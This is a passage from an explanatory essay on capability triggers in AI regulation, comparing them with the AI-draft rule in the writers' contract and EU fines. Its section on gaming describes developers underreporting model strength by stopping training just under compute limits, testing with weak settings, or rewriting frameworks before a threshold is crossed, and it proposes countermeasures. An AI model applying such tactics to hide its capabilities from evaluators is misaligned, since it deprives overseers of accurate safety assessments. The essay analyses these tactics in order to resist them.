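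An alarm this early will seem premature to most people and will often be false, but it may still be worth acting on. If a response costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of harm, acting is worthwhile whenever the chance of that harm is above 2 percent. But too many false alarms make people stop responding. Grace once had to leave an Oxford dormitory for so many alarms in quick succession that the last one caused little concern about fire.

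The parties must also trust whoever assesses the result. Disputes under the writers' contract can go to arbitrators, so neither the Guild nor the studios can decide alone who is right. AI companies, by contrast, assess their own models. Amodei's plan would bring in outsiders, but David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules for its own benefit. Whether or not that is fair, people who suspect a company's motives won't accept its tests as proof that a rule should bind its competitors.

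Finally, ignoring the trigger has to have consequences. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that breaks its own voluntary framework mainly risks criticism, and it can avoid some of it by changing the framework first.

By these standards, the rule on AI drafts in the writers' contract is better designed than most thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It is also much easier to apply, because a studio knows when it has handed someone an AI screenplay, but the exact point at which a model becomes dangerous is unknown.

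### Gaming and false precision

The main objection to triggers is that people will game them. Companies usually want high scores, but they have a reason to aim low when a high score brings restrictions. A developer could stop training just short of a compute limit, argue that the test measures the wrong thing, or test its model with weak settings, which might make the model look weaker in a safety report than in an advertisement.

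The 2025 survey is a small test of this worry. Many forecasters expected companies to avoid reporting good results on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, because a high score would invite scrutiny. The median forecast was 62 percent, but the best reported score was 82 percent, so fear of scrutiny evidently didn't keep good results hidden. A high score on Cybench carried no legal penalty, though, so this is weak evidence of how companies would behave if a high score could delay a product.

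Outside testers can make gaming harder by keeping their tasks private and choosing the settings themselves. They can also use several indicators, since keeping all of them low is harder than keeping one low. To do this, testers need access to the model and its records, which voluntary frameworks don't guarantee.

Critics also object that an exact threshold can make people think the risk is better understood than it is. A model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations isn't noticeably more dangerous than one trained with 0.9 × 10²⁵, but EU law presumes a systemic risk only in the first. The usual reply is that speed limits have the same defect. Officials who must allow or block a release need a threshold somewhere, and choosing it beforehand makes it harder to favor a particular company. The EU's exceptions also let officials correct mistakes on both sides of the threshold.

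A rough indicator is easier to defend when the response it triggers imposes little burden. Crossing a compute threshold is a reasonable ground for requiring a notice and a set of tests. Blocking a release is a far heavier burden and should depend on the test results.

OpenAI may have been right to drop persuasion, but it made that decision about its own products. A law could keep an old threshold in force until an outside body approves the replacement. Companies would have to keep using some bad tests for longer, but they couldn't remove a threshold just as their models were about to cross it.
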